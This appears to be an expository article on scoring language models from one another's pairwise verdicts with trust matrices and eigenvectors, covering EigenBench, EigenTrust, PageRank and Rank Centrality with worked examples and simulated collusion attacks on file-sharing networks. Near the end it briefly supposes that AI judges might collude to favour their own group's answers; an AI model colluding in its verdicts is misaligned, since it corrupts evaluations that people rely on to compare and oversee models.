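# Scoring AI models from one another's pairwise verdicts with a trust matrix and its principal eigenvector

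## From verdicts to a trust matrix and a score

Much of what people ask language models to do, such as giving advice or summarizing a text, can be done well or badly but has no answer key. People who want to rank models on such work therefore tend to compare answers two at a time. They put one question to two models and ask a judge which answer is better. The judge may be a person or another large language model (LLM), and using a model this way is called LLM-as-a-judge. In peer evaluation, the models being tested do the judging, so each is both a judge and a candidate (a model whose answers are judged).

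The judges' decisions fit into a square table with one row per judge and one column per candidate. Counting wins is the obvious way to turn the table into a ranking. Another way is to compute the table's principal eigenvector, which gives each model a score proportional to the total support it gets from the judges, with each judge's support weighted by that judge's own score. Google's PageRank orders web pages on this principle, and EigenTrust, a 2003 reputation system, applied it to file-sharing networks. EigenBench, a 2025 benchmark for the values of language models, applies it to models that judge one another.

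### Why let models judge

Cost is the usual reason for using model judges instead of human annotators. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says model judges make large benchmarks and continuous monitoring affordable, where human annotation would be slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) says that in some settings human labels may no longer be a reliable ground truth.

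Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have models judge one another for a different reason. They want to measure traits such as kindness and loyalty. Nobody can write an answer key for such traits, because reasonable judges disagree about, for example, whether a response is kind or fawning. So they let each model apply its own interpretation of the trait and look for a consensus among the interpretations.

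A verdict is a judge's decision on one pair of answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which gives the judge a question and two answers and tells it to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth and to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge writes a short explanation, then a letter for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Chang and colleagues give an example of a verdict on kindness in their conference slides. Asked how humans will become extinct, DeepSeek v3 wrote a comic routine about a species tripping over its own shoelaces, and Grok 4 mused that extinction is not inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, as judge, chose Grok 4's answer because it found cynical mockery in the other.

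The judges in that experiment do not see which model wrote which answer, as is common practice. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a peer evaluation in which every model receives all the answers to a question, including its own, in random order and without names, and ranks them. Each ranking contains a verdict on every pair of answers.

The accuracy of the verdicts depends a great deal on the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested a panel of models on four sets of human-labelled judging tasks. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the small model Qwen3-1.7B picked the right answer 46.3% of the time, no better than chance, while GLM-5.1 did so 90.0% of the time. The better judges were also more consistent. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while MiniMax-M2.7 still changed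 14.7%. The best judge also varied between sets. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on a broader set named PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of everyday human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena.

Collecting more verdicts may not cancel out the errors in them. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B for five verdicts on each LLMBar pair and took the majority, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model made nearly the same mistakes each time. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. So it matters which models judge and how much weight each one gets.

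### Counting wins

Suppose three models, A, B and C, judge one another's answers as well as their own. Each judge compares each pair of models (A against B, A against C, B against C) once on each of 20 different questions, which gives 60 verdicts per judge and 180 in all. This example has no ties, but evaluators commonly count a tie as half a win for each side.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Verdicts |
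|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Judge B | 30 | 21 | 9 | 60 |
| Judge C | 6 | 33 | 21 | 60 |
| All judges | 66 | 72 | 42 | 180 |

Judge A's row could have come from verdicts in which A's answers beat B's 14 to 6 and C's 16 to 4, and B's answers beat C's 12 to 8.

A candidate's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins across all judges, counted equally. Each candidate appears in 40 of each judge's comparisons, or 120 in total. A wins 66 of its 120 (55%), B wins 72 (60%), and C wins 42 (35%), so B is the best model by this measure.

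Win rates are fair only if the candidates face comparable opponents, because a model that mostly meets weak ones will have an inflated win rate. The standard correction is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength and assumes that a candidate of strength s beats one of strength r with probability s/(s + r). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. For judge A's 60 verdicts, the strengths are in the proportions 0.597, 0.245 and 0.158. With these strengths, the model predicts that A beats B in 14.2 of 20 comparisons, A beats C in 15.8 and B beats C in 12.2, which is close to judge A's actual counts of 14, 16 and 12.

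Evaluators often report strengths on the Elo scale, a logarithmic scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. Equally rated players can each expect half the game points. A lead of 100 rating points raises the stronger player's expected share to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. Judge A's verdicts put A about 155 rating points above B.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of opponents. When every pair meets equally often, as in the example, it ranks the candidates in the same order as the win rate does. If it is fitted to the pooled verdicts, it does not correct for the quality of judges, because it gives the worst judge's verdicts the same weight as the best judge's.

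### One unit of trust per judge

To treat judges differently one has to keep them apart, so the rows of the table have to stay separate. Dividing each row by its sum, here 60, turns the table of wins into a trust matrix:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Judge B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Judge C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Row normalisation makes each judge's entries sum to one, so each entry is the share of that judge's trust given to a candidate.

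Row normalisation doesn't affect the scores in the example, because all three judges cast 60 verdicts and every row is divided by the same number. It matters if judge C casts ten times as many verdicts as the others, perhaps because it is the cheapest to run, with the same preferences as before. Its row of wins becomes 60, 330 and 210, and the pooled win rates become 25% for A, 77% for B and 48% for C. Model A drops from a close second to a distant last, though no judge's preferences have changed. Computing the eigenvector from the raw counts doesn't solve the problem, since the scores are then 0.171 for A, 0.512 for B and 0.317 for C, which is not far from judge C's own row. With row normalisation, judge C's row is still 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. Its 600 verdicts measure its preferences more precisely than 60 would, without giving them more weight.

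Participants with something to gain pose a greater danger than accidents of scheduling. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina normalise ratings because dishonest participants could otherwise give one another arbitrarily high ratings and everyone else arbitrarily low ones. In *Spectral Ranking*, a history of such methods, Vigna (2009) traces this normalisation, which divides each row by its sum, to John R. Seeley's 1949 work on who likes whom in a group of people.

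Normalisation makes trust relative, a drawback that Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. If a judge gives two candidates the same share, we can't tell whether it would rate both as excellent or both as mediocre. A judge that would rate every response poorly still distributes one unit of trust, the same total as a judge that would rate them all highly.

The shares also depend on whether a row is computed from win counts or from Bradley–Terry strengths. With three candidates, a model that wins all 40 of its comparisons under a judge receives only 40 of that judge's 60 wins, so no entry can exceed two thirds. With n candidates, the ceiling is 2/n. Shares of Bradley–Terry strength have no such ceiling, and they spread the candidates further apart: judge A's row would be 0.597, 0.245, 0.158 instead of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20. EigenBench builds its rows from fitted strengths. The example uses shares of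 wins because anyone can check them by hand.

### Should every judge count the same?

The equal-weight average of the three rows is 0.367 for A, 0.400 for B and 0.233 for C. It ranks the models in the same order as the win rate, with B first. Judges A and B each give model A half of their trust, but judge C gives it a tenth, and C's row is enough to put model B ahead.

If we knew how good each judge was, we could weight the rows accordingly. An answer key makes this possible for some tasks, but judgments of kindness or good advice need a stand-in for the judge's quality. The eigenvector method uses how well the judge does as a candidate, which is the only other information in the table. Chang and colleagues state as a key premise that a model whose behaviour better fits the values in question is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour fits them. They doubt that this holds for every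 trait. In a footnote, they write that kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better than others at recognising plain speech.

The evidence conflicts on whether models that solve tasks well also judge them well. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models' accuracy at solving tasks correlated with their accuracy at judging solutions, at 0.795 on mathematics problems, 0.708 on a broad exam of general knowledge and 0.899 on programming. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found the same link on individual questions, where even a judge with high overall agreement with human annotators struggled on those it could not have answered. Good reference answers can weaken the link, since a small judge given them agreed with the annotators better than a stronger judge given machine-made ones.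 *Do Before You Judge* (2025), however, reports that the correlation between answering well and judging well is generally weak under ordinary prompting. It rose by 0.35 on average when the judge first produced its own answer.

All three studies use tasks with known right answers. On such tasks there is reason to expect the premise to hold, because the knowledge needed to solve a problem also helps in spotting wrong solutions. High correlations on programming tasks are little evidence that being kind is similarly connected to recognising kindness, so users of the method have to assume the premise for subjective traits.

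### Scores that weight the judges

Grant the premise, and the scores have to satisfy a circular requirement. Write a, b and c for the scores of the three models, with a + b + c = 1. Each model's score should be the trust it receives, with each judge's trust weighted by the judge's own score. Reading down the columns of the trust matrix gives

a = 0.50a + 0.50b + 0.10c

b = 0.30a + 0.35b + 0.55c

c = 0.20a + 0.15b + 0.35c

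In matrix notation this is t = tT, where T is the trust matrix and t is the row vector of the models' trust scores. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 1, the largest a row-normalised matrix can have, so t is the principal eigenvector.

We can solve the equations directly for three models, but power iteration is more useful for larger tables and for seeing what the weighting does. It first computes the candidates' scores with every judge weighted equally. It then uses those scores as the judges' new weights and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

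| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.213 |

The first step gives the equal-weight average, with B ahead. In the second step, judge C has a weight of only 0.233, so its low score for A counts for less. A's new score is 0.367 × 0.50 + 0.400 × 0.50 + 0.233 × 0.10 = 0.407, which puts it in the lead. The remaining error shrinks roughly sevenfold per step, and the scores converge to 0.415 for A, 0.372 for B and 0.213 for C. A therefore ranks first by trust score, although B has the highest win rate on the same 180 verdicts.

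According to Vigna, the Austrian chess player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed in 1873 to refine tournament results by crediting each player with the scores of the opponents he had beaten and half the scores of those he had drawn with. One could then repeat the procedure on the new scores. In 1895 Edmund Landau, in his first published paper, objected that the ranking depends on the number of repetitions. He proposed using scores that another repetition would only multiply by a common factor, which form an eigenvector. In the table above, for example, B ranks first after one step but A ranks first after two.

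Kamvar and colleagues describe the iteration through a single participant, who asks those they trust for opinions and weights each opinion by how much they trust its source. The participant then asks the friends of those people, and then the friends of those friends. If the network is well enough connected, all participants who continue long enough arrive at the same scores, no matter whom they asked first.

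A model's trust score can also be understood as the share of time it would spend as judge in the long run if one model judged at a time and each judge picked its successor at random, in proportion to how much it trusts each model. Judge A would pick itself with probability 0.50, B with probability 0.30 and C with probability 0.20. This matches the equations above, where A's share is the sum, over all three models, of each model's share times the probability that it picks A. In the example, A is judge 41.5% of the time, B 37.2% and C 21.3%. Chang and colleagues call this arrangement a "rotating judgeship", and it resembles PageRank's imaginary web surfer, who follows links at random.

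The picture also explains why the scores are called a left eigenvector. Multiplying the matrix by the scores on the left adds up the trust that each model receives. Multiplying on the right adds up, for each judge, the scores of the candidates it trusts. The resulting equation is useless here because every row sums to one, so giving all models the same score always satisfies it. Vigna's general rule is to use the left eigenvector when the entries of a table record endorsement and the right eigenvector when they record who beats whom, as in Landau's chess tables.

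Trust scores must sum to one, so they get smaller as models join. To make them easier to read, Chang and colleagues multiply each score by the number of models, so that an average model gets 1. They then convert the result to an Elo-style score, 1500 + 400 log10(Nt), where N is the number of models and t is the trust score. An average model gets 1500 on this scale. In the example, A gets 1538, B 1519 and C 1423. These are rescaled trust scores, so A's 19-point lead over B does not predict how often A's answers would win against B's, as a lead in chess ratings would.

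### When the method has an answer

A circular definition like this one might have no solution, or several. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius proved in the early twentieth century, gives two conditions that rule this out. The matrix must have no negative entries, and every judge must be linked to every candidate by a chain of models in which each gives some trust to the next. Exactly one set of scores then solves t = tT and sums to one, and every score in it is positive.

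Reachability can fail in different ways. Suppose four models form two pairs, and each model gives trust only within its pair. Then any division of trust between the pairs, including all of it to one pair, can solve the equation, and the verdicts provide no way to compare the pairs. Or suppose that judges A and B never prefer C's answers to any others, while judge C gives A and B some of its trust. Then there is one solution, but C's score is zero and its verdicts have no effect, because in the rotating judgeship C eventually leaves office and never returns.

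Power iteration is certain to converge from any starting weights only if a second condition also holds. The lengths of all the loops, meaning chains of trust that lead from a model back to itself, must have no common factor greater than one. Suppose that A divides its trust equally between B and C, and that B and C each give all of theirs to A. Every model is reachable from every other, and the scores are one half for A and a quarter each for B and C. But every loop has an even number of steps, and power iteration from equal weights never reaches those scores. The first step gives A two thirds and the others a sixth each, the second restores equal weights, and the cycle repeats forever. The second condition is met if even one model gives itself a little trust, since that is a loop of length one. In the three-model example every entry is positive, so both conditions hold. Where they might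 not hold, designers can secure them by damping, which mixes a small fixed share of trust into every row.

A unique solution may still be sensitive to small changes in the matrix entries. Vigna notes that when Landau returned to the subject in 1915, he printed an example from his correspondence with Perron in which such changes produced paradoxical results. The three-model example is also fairly sensitive. If judge B had decided four of its 60 verdicts for its own answers instead of A's, B would also lead on trust score.

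The calculation lowers judge C's weight from a third to about a fifth because judges A and B rate C's answers poorly, without any check of how well C judges. Even with a million verdicts and a comfortable margin, it would be unclear whether C deserves the lower weight. C may be careless or favor long answers, in which case the reduction is deserved. But if model A writes fluent answers with mistakes that only C detects, the weighting has discounted the best judge of the three. The trust matrix and the scores are identical in both cases.

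## EigenTrust in file-sharing networks

EigenTrust began as a defence against fake files. In the early 2000s, millions of people exchanged music and films over peer-to-peer networks such as Gnutella and KaZaA, in which files travel between users' computers (the peers) without a central server. Anyone could join under an invented name and offer any file under any title. Many people who tried to download Madonna's song "American Life" got a recording in which she told them off for file sharing. *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, by Liang, Kumar and colleagues, describes planting fakes in large volumes as one way to fight the sharing of copyrighted files. Attackers also targeted users' computers. The VBS.Gnutella worm copied itself into a peer's Gnutella folder and edited the settings so that the program would share it.

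Kamvar and colleagues, then at Stanford University, wanted to identify the peers that supply fake files. This seemed more promising than looking for the files themselves, because one malicious peer can generate an unlimited number of them. They wanted a reputation system in which peers enforce their own standards without a central authority and reputations belong to usernames, not real-world identities. The system should also give newcomers no advantage, require little computation, and resist subversion by groups of colluding peers. The auction site eBay already had a successful system, which added up the ratings that buyers and sellers had given one another over six months, but it stored them centrally. Earlier proposals for peer-to-peer networks either consulted only a few peers or congested the network by asking all of them at every query.

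### The debt to PageRank

The solution came from PageRank, the web search method of Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, which treats a link as an endorsement. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and its own score is the sum of what it receives. A page with a score of 0.06 and three links passes 0.02 to each. PageRank models this as a surfer following links at random. At each step, the surfer has a fixed chance, commonly 15%, of jumping to a page picked at random from the whole web, which prevents the surfer from getting stuck in a group of pages with no links out.

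Kamvar and colleagues' EigenTrust adapts PageRank to file-sharing networks, replacing pages with peers and links with download records. Each peer divides its trust among the peers it has downloaded from in proportion to its experience with each, rather than equally, and the random jumps lead only to a few peers chosen in advance.

EigenTrust assumes that trust is transitive. If a peer has supplied me with real files, I have reason to believe what it reports about other suppliers, since a peer that is honest about its files is probably honest in its ratings too. Chang and colleagues' corresponding premise in EigenBench is that kinder models are better judges of kindness, which concerns skill rather than honesty.

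### Local trust

After each download, a peer records whether the result was satisfactory. A fake file counts as unsatisfactory, and so can an interrupted transfer. The peer's local trust in a supplier is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Kamvar and colleagues set negative values to zero and then apply row normalisation. If s_ij is peer i's local trust in peer j, the entry in the trust matrix is

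c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Here is an invented example of peer 1's experience with four others:

| Supplier | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Local trust | Share of peer 1's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Peer 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Peer 4 | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| Peer 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Peer 2 gets twice as much trust as peer 3, although only peer 3 has a clean record. Local trust depends on the volume of good service as well as its quality, so a peer that supplied 100 good files and 90 fakes would get as much trust as peer 2.

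The rest of the calculation is the friends-of-friends averaging from the previous section. Kamvar and colleagues call the trust matrix C and write the scores as a column, so their equation t = Cᵀt is the same as t = tT.

Nobody checks the ratings a peer reports, but normalisation keeps the peer from gaining influence by inflating them. A malicious peer that reports a million satisfactory downloads from an accomplice still has only one unit of trust to give. That unit is weighted by the peer's own score, so a peer with a score of 0.001 can pass on no more than 0.001. Normalisation also keeps the sum of the scores at one after every step, so the network never has to rescale them, which Kamvar and colleagues consider impractical in a large distributed system.

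Besides making trust relative, normalisation fails to distinguish proven cheats from strangers, a drawback that "The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" acknowledges. In the table, peer 4, a proven cheat, and peer 5, a stranger, both get zero.

Giving known cheats the same score as strangers discards information, but it suits a network where users can easily change names. If strangers scored higher, a cheat could raise its score by leaving and rejoining under a new name.

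Penalties are more useful when participants can't easily shed their identities. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, adapts PageRank to software agents that delegate tasks to one another, and adds negative links for agents that others have flagged, for example as spammers. Subtracting trust could prevent the scores from converging, so the weight of the flags must be limited. Seliuchenko proves that the scores converge when α(1 + β) < 1, where α is the share of trust that follows links and β is the weight of the flags. The suggested values, α = 0.85 and β = 0.15, give 0.9775. In a test with 50 agents, flags against two malicious ones cut their reputations by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of the legitimate agents unchanged.

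### Pre-trusted peers

Kamvar and colleagues observe that a network often has a few members everyone has reason to trust, such as its designers and first users, who have little motive to destroy what they built. EigenTrust represents these pre-trusted peers with a distribution p that gives each of them equal weight and everyone else zero.

The distribution has three uses. Power iteration starts from p instead of equal weights, which generally makes it converge faster when malicious peers are present. A peer that has downloaded nothing, or that has no positive rating for anyone, has no row to normalise, so p serves as its row. And p is the basis of the damping, which replaces a fraction a of every peer's trust with trust in the pre-trusted peers:

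t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

In the random-walk picture, someone looking for reputable peers usually moves from the current peer to one that peer trusts, but with probability a they jump to a pre-trusted peer instead.

The jump matters most when there is a malicious collective, a group whose members give high trust to one another and none to anyone else. Let x be the collective's combined score, and suppose that the other peers place 1% of their trust in it, perhaps because a member once supplied a good file. Without damping, trust enters the collective at every step and never leaves. The collective ends up with all of it (x = 1), however small the leak. With damping, and with no pre-trusted peer in the collective, the scores settle where

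x = (1 − a)(x + 0.01(1 − x))

At a = 0.15, the value commonly used in PageRank, x is 0.054. If the others give the collective no trust, x is zero, whatever the members report about one another.

This protection depends on who the pre-trusted peers are. If one of three pre-trusted peers belongs to the collective in the example, the collective's score rises from 0.054 to 0.37. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a collective, and they suggest choosing very few. They leave open how best to choose these peers.

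Damping also ensures that the equation has exactly one solution and that power iteration finds it, because the walk can jump to a pre-trusted peer from anywhere, including from that peer itself. The scores converge even if the network contains a newcomer whom nobody trusts yet, but the newcomer's score is zero because neither C nor p leads to it. Kamvar and colleagues write that damping links every peer to every other by a chain of trust, which isn't quite true of such a network.

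The same device appeared in web search at the same 2003 conference. In *Scaling Personalized Web Search*, Jeh and Widom let the surfer jump back to a set of pages that one user prefers, such as bookmarks. The resulting scores favour those pages, then the pages they link to, and so on. EigenTrust's scores likewise depend on a chosen set of peers, and somebody has to choose them, which fits poorly with the aim of doing without a central authority. In simulations, however, the chosen peers scored above average but rarely came first.

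### Computing the scores without a centre

Each peer can compute its own score by asking the peers that have downloaded from it for their current scores, multiplied by the share of trust they give it. It adds up the answers, applies the damping and sends its new score, multiplied by the matching share of trust, to each peer it has downloaded from. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores stopped changing noticeably after fewer than ten rounds. But a malicious peer could lie about its own score, so the secure version assigns the calculation to several other peers, called score managers. A hash function turns the peer's identifier into effectively random positions in the network, and the peers covering those positions become its managers. A peer can't choose its managers, and they don't know whose score they are computing. If they report different results, a majority vote decides.

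### Choosing a supplier

Kamvar and colleagues tested a policy of downloading from the most trusted peer that offers the file. In a network of 20 good peers with no attackers, the load piled up on a single peer. Each satisfactory download raised that peer's score, which brought it more downloads, until it was on course to supply virtually every file it could. This happened to a different peer in each run, so early luck evidently determined which one.

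Selecting peers with probability proportional to their trust scores worked better. The busiest peer then handled 8% of the downloads, and the network kept out fake files just as well. Because a newcomer with a score of zero would never be selected under this rule, the policy reserves 10% of selections for peers with a score of zero.

Kamvar and colleagues also proposed giving peers with high scores faster connections. Such incentives would have been useful on Gnutella, where, according to measurements they cite, fewer than 7% of peers supplied more than half of the files and as many as a quarter shared nothing.

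### Simulated attacks

The evidence that EigenTrust resists attack comes from simulations. The base setting has 60 good peers, 42 malicious peers and 3 pre-trusted peers, so attackers make up 40% of the network. Kamvar and colleagues made the attackers powerful. Each starts with connections to the ten best-connected peers, while a good peer starts with two neighbours. Each attacker also responds to the top 20% of queries for the most popular material. Good peers mistakenly supply a fake file 5% of the time. Each experiment runs for 30 cycles of 50 query rounds, and results are averaged over five experiments.

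In the simplest attack, malicious peers act alone. They always supply fake files, and they give high ratings to anyone who supplies fakes to them. They rarely meet one another, so they collect little trust. When peers used the scores to choose suppliers, about 10% of downloads were fakes.

The attackers then formed a closed ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. With 40% of the peers malicious, about 87% of downloads were fakes when peers chose suppliers at random, and about 10% when they used trust scores. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining fakes to mistakes by good peers. Some of the others presumably came from the selections reserved for peers with no trust, since malicious peers are eligible for them.

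The pre-trusted peers kept the ring from gaining anything. Without them, Kamvar and colleagues write, forming a collective "heavily boosts the trust values of malicious nodes". They give no figure, but in the calculation above, a collective that attracts 1% of the others' trust ends with all of the trust if there is no damping and about 5% if there is. The principal eigenvector alone therefore offers little defence against collusion. EigenTrust resists collusion by tying the scores to peers whose honesty the designers have vouched for.

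Attackers can do better if they earn some trust from good peers. In a network of 53 good peers, including 3 pre-trusted ones, and 20 malicious peers, Kamvar and colleagues varied how often the attackers supplied real files as camouflage. The damage peaked when they did so half the time, with 28% of download requests returning a fake. Half is also the threshold for local trust, because a peer that supplies more fakes than good files eventually loses all its positive ratings. In one run with 30% good files, the attackers had to serve 1,850 good files to deliver 5,000 fakes. Once the share of good files exceeded 20%, the extra good files they had to serve outnumbered the extra fakes they delivered.

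In the "spy" strategy, some malicious peers supply only good files and pass all the trust they earn to partners who supply only fakes. A spy's file record stays clean indefinitely, so the system never detects it. Transitive trust fails here because spies supply good files but rate other peers dishonestly. Kamvar and colleagues think attackers would probably choose this strategy against a trust-based network. By their count, 500 good uploads led to about 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 under the camouflage strategy.

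That comparison probably overstates the advantage of spies, because the spy experiment had 40 malicious peers and the camouflage experiment had 20. One configuration in the spy experiment had no spies, and its attackers delivered almost as many fakes as those in the other configurations while serving only about 100 good files. In every configuration, the network did better with trust scores than without them.

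Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust works in simulations even when 70% of the peers are malicious, but the simulations assume that the network computes the scores correctly. In the secure version, score managers vote on each peer's score, and a collective with more than 40% of the peers could influence the votes. An attacker could reach that size by creating fake identities, which could also fill the download selections reserved for unknown peers. Kamvar and colleagues propose making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring users to solve a puzzle that computers can't. They offer no defence against a peer that supplies one virus in every hundred files and so keeps an almost perfect record.

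In *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, Song and Barber (2026) class EigenTrust as an early reputation-based model and describe such models as vulnerable to fake identities, collusion and fake reviews. The EigenTrust simulations are consistent with this, since they show resistance to particular attacks in networks where the pre-trusted peers are honest.

### When the peers are AI judges

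EigenTrust and EigenBench compute the same kind of eigenvector from different kinds of evidence. A peer in a file-sharing network rates each supplier on the files it has downloaded from that supplier, regardless of what other suppliers offer. An AI judge in EigenBench compares two candidates' answers, and even if both are poor, one wins unless the judge declares a tie. A candidate can therefore earn trust just by being less bad than its opponents. A judge that finds every answer poor still gives all its trust to the candidates, whereas a peer that receives only fake files has no positive ratings, so its trust goes to the pre-trusted peers by default.

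Chang and colleagues also have to fit a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts before they can fill a trust matrix, whereas a file-sharing peer computes its local trust by subtraction. TrustFlow is closer to the original design. Each link records that one agent has used another's services, and it has triple weight if the first agent paid.

People can usually tell whether a file is fake by opening it, so two honest peers should agree about a supplier that treats them alike. A group of peers that praises a notorious source of fakes is probably lying. But honest judges can disagree about whether an answer is kind, so when a group of AI judges favours its own members' answers, shared taste may explain the pattern just as well as collusion.

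In EigenTrust, most entries in C are zero because most peers never deal with each other, and a peer doesn't download from itself. In EigenBench, by contrast, a model may judge its own answers, and the fitted strengths are always positive, so every judge gives every candidate at least a little trust. Power iteration therefore converges without damping, and Chang and colleagues run it undamped from equal weights in their main method. Omitting damping also means that the scores aren't anchored to parties chosen from outside.

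In an appendix, Chang and colleagues restore the anchor by adding human judges. With one person, each row of the trust matrix becomes a weighted average of the model's own trust, with weight 1 − p, and the person's trust in the candidates, with weight p. (Here p is a single number, not a distribution over peers.) Pre-trusted peers receive the damping share themselves, but the human judges aren't candidates, so their share goes to the models whose answers they prefer. Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people on the trait of kindness. Without any human weight, the models' scores generally lay between the two people's scores. Two people are too few to show that the models' consensus matches human opinion in general, and whoever runs the benchmark still has to choose p.

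## Rank Centrality: an eigenvector over opponents instead of judges

EigenTrust and EigenBench use an eigenvector to give more weight to the opinions of high-scoring judges. An older family of methods uses one to give more credit for beating high-scoring opponents. The two are easy to confuse in peer evaluation because both start from a square table with the same models as rows and columns. In a trust matrix, the entry in row A and column B records how much A, as a judge, favours B's answers. In a table of contests, the same entry records how often A's answers beat B's, whoever the judge was.

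### Credit for beating strong opponents

Landau's work on chess tournaments belongs to the older family, and statisticians returned to the idea in the 1950s. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) credits Wei with a 1952 method that ranks items by the leading eigenvector of a table of one person's comparisons of every pair. Kendall extended it in 1955 to comparisons by several people. In this Kendall–Wei method, each item's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of the items it beat.

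Suppose four players all play one another once. Ann beats Ben and Cara, Ben beats Cara and Dan, Cara beats Dan, and Dan beats Ann. Ann and Ben have two wins each, and Cara and Dan have one each. The Kendall–Wei scores are 0.321 for Ann, 0.283 for Ben, 0.165 for Cara and 0.230 for Dan. Dan ranks above Cara, although he lost to her, because his only win was over the top player.

The size of a Kendall–Wei score is harder to interpret. Ann's score is nearly twice Cara's, but that doesn't mean Ann would beat Cara two times in three. Negahban and colleagues complain that the literature on such methods almost never explains when to choose one over another. They designed Rank Centrality to estimate specific quantities, the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model.

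### A walk from losers to winners

Rank Centrality imagines a walk that drifts from candidates to those who beat them. Let a_ij be the share of the comparisons between i and j that j won, and let d be the largest number of opponents that any candidate has met. At each step, the walk moves from i to j with probability

P_ij = a_ij / d

and stays at i with whatever probability is left over. A candidate's score is the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run, which is its entry in the left principal eigenvector of P.

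In judge A's 60 verdicts from the three-model example, A beat B 14 to 6 and C 16 to 4, and B beat C 12 to 8. Each model has two opponents, so d is 2. From A, the walk moves to B with probability 0.15, moves to C with probability 0.10 and stays at A with probability 0.75. The long-run shares are 0.596 for A, 0.248 for B and 0.156 for C. The fitted Bradley–Terry strengths for the same verdicts were 0.597, 0.245 and 0.158.

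To see why the two nearly coincide, suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with strengths w, and that the observed shares match the true probabilities, so that a_ij = w_j / (w_i + w_j). Start with an amount w_i of probability on each candidate i (the total needn't be one yet). In one step, the amount that flows from i to j is

w_i × (1/d) × w_j / (w_i + w_j)

and the amount that flows from j to i is

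w_j × (1/d) × w_i / (w_i + w_j)

These amounts are equal, a property called detailed balance. Because the flows between each pair cancel, a step leaves every candidate's share unchanged. The strengths, divided by their sum, are therefore the long-run shares. As long as a chain of comparisons links every candidate to every other, no other distribution stays unchanged, and it doesn't matter which pairs met.

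### Equal schedules

When every pair meets equally often, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths rank the candidates in the same order as win rates. This is because the fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the strengths that make the verdicts most probable, and those strengths make each candidate's expected number of wins equal its actual number. In the fit to judge A's verdicts, the predictions for A were slightly off against each opponent, but they added up to A's actual 30 wins.

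If every pair meets m times, the condition for candidate i is

wins of i = m × Σ_{j≠i} w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Adding m/2 to both sides treats i as if it had also met itself m times and won half. The sum then runs over the same opponents for every candidate and increases with w_i, so a candidate with more wins must have a higher fitted strength. Win rate and fitted strength therefore give the same order.

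Eigenvector methods can give a different order from Bradley–Terry even on an equal schedule. Ann and Ben have two wins each, so their fitted Bradley–Terry strengths are equal, and so are Cara's and Dan's. Rank Centrality gives Ann 0.4, Ben 0.3, Cara 0.1 and Dan 0.2. For a given schedule, the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on each player's number of wins. If the model holds, the fact that Ann beat Ben and Cara rather than Cara and Dan adds no information about her strength, and the gap that Rank Centrality puts between Ann and Ben is noise.

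### Unequal schedules

Win rates can mislead badly when candidates face different opponents. Suppose four models have strengths 6, 4, 3 and 1, and only three pairs meet, 20 times each, with results that match the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly:

| Model | Strength | Opponents | Wins | Win rate | Rank Centrality | Row-normalised walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | Q | 12 of 20 | 60% | 0.429 | 0.304 |
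| Q | 4 | P, S | 24 of 40 | 60% | 0.286 | 0.405 |
| R | 3 | S | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.214 | 0.095 |
| S | 1 | Q, R | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 0.071 | 0.196 |

Model R has the highest win rate because it met only S, the weakest model. A thousand times as many comparisons on the same schedule would not change the win rates. Rank Centrality recovers the true ratio of strengths, 6 to 4 to 3 to 1, as would maximum likelihood.

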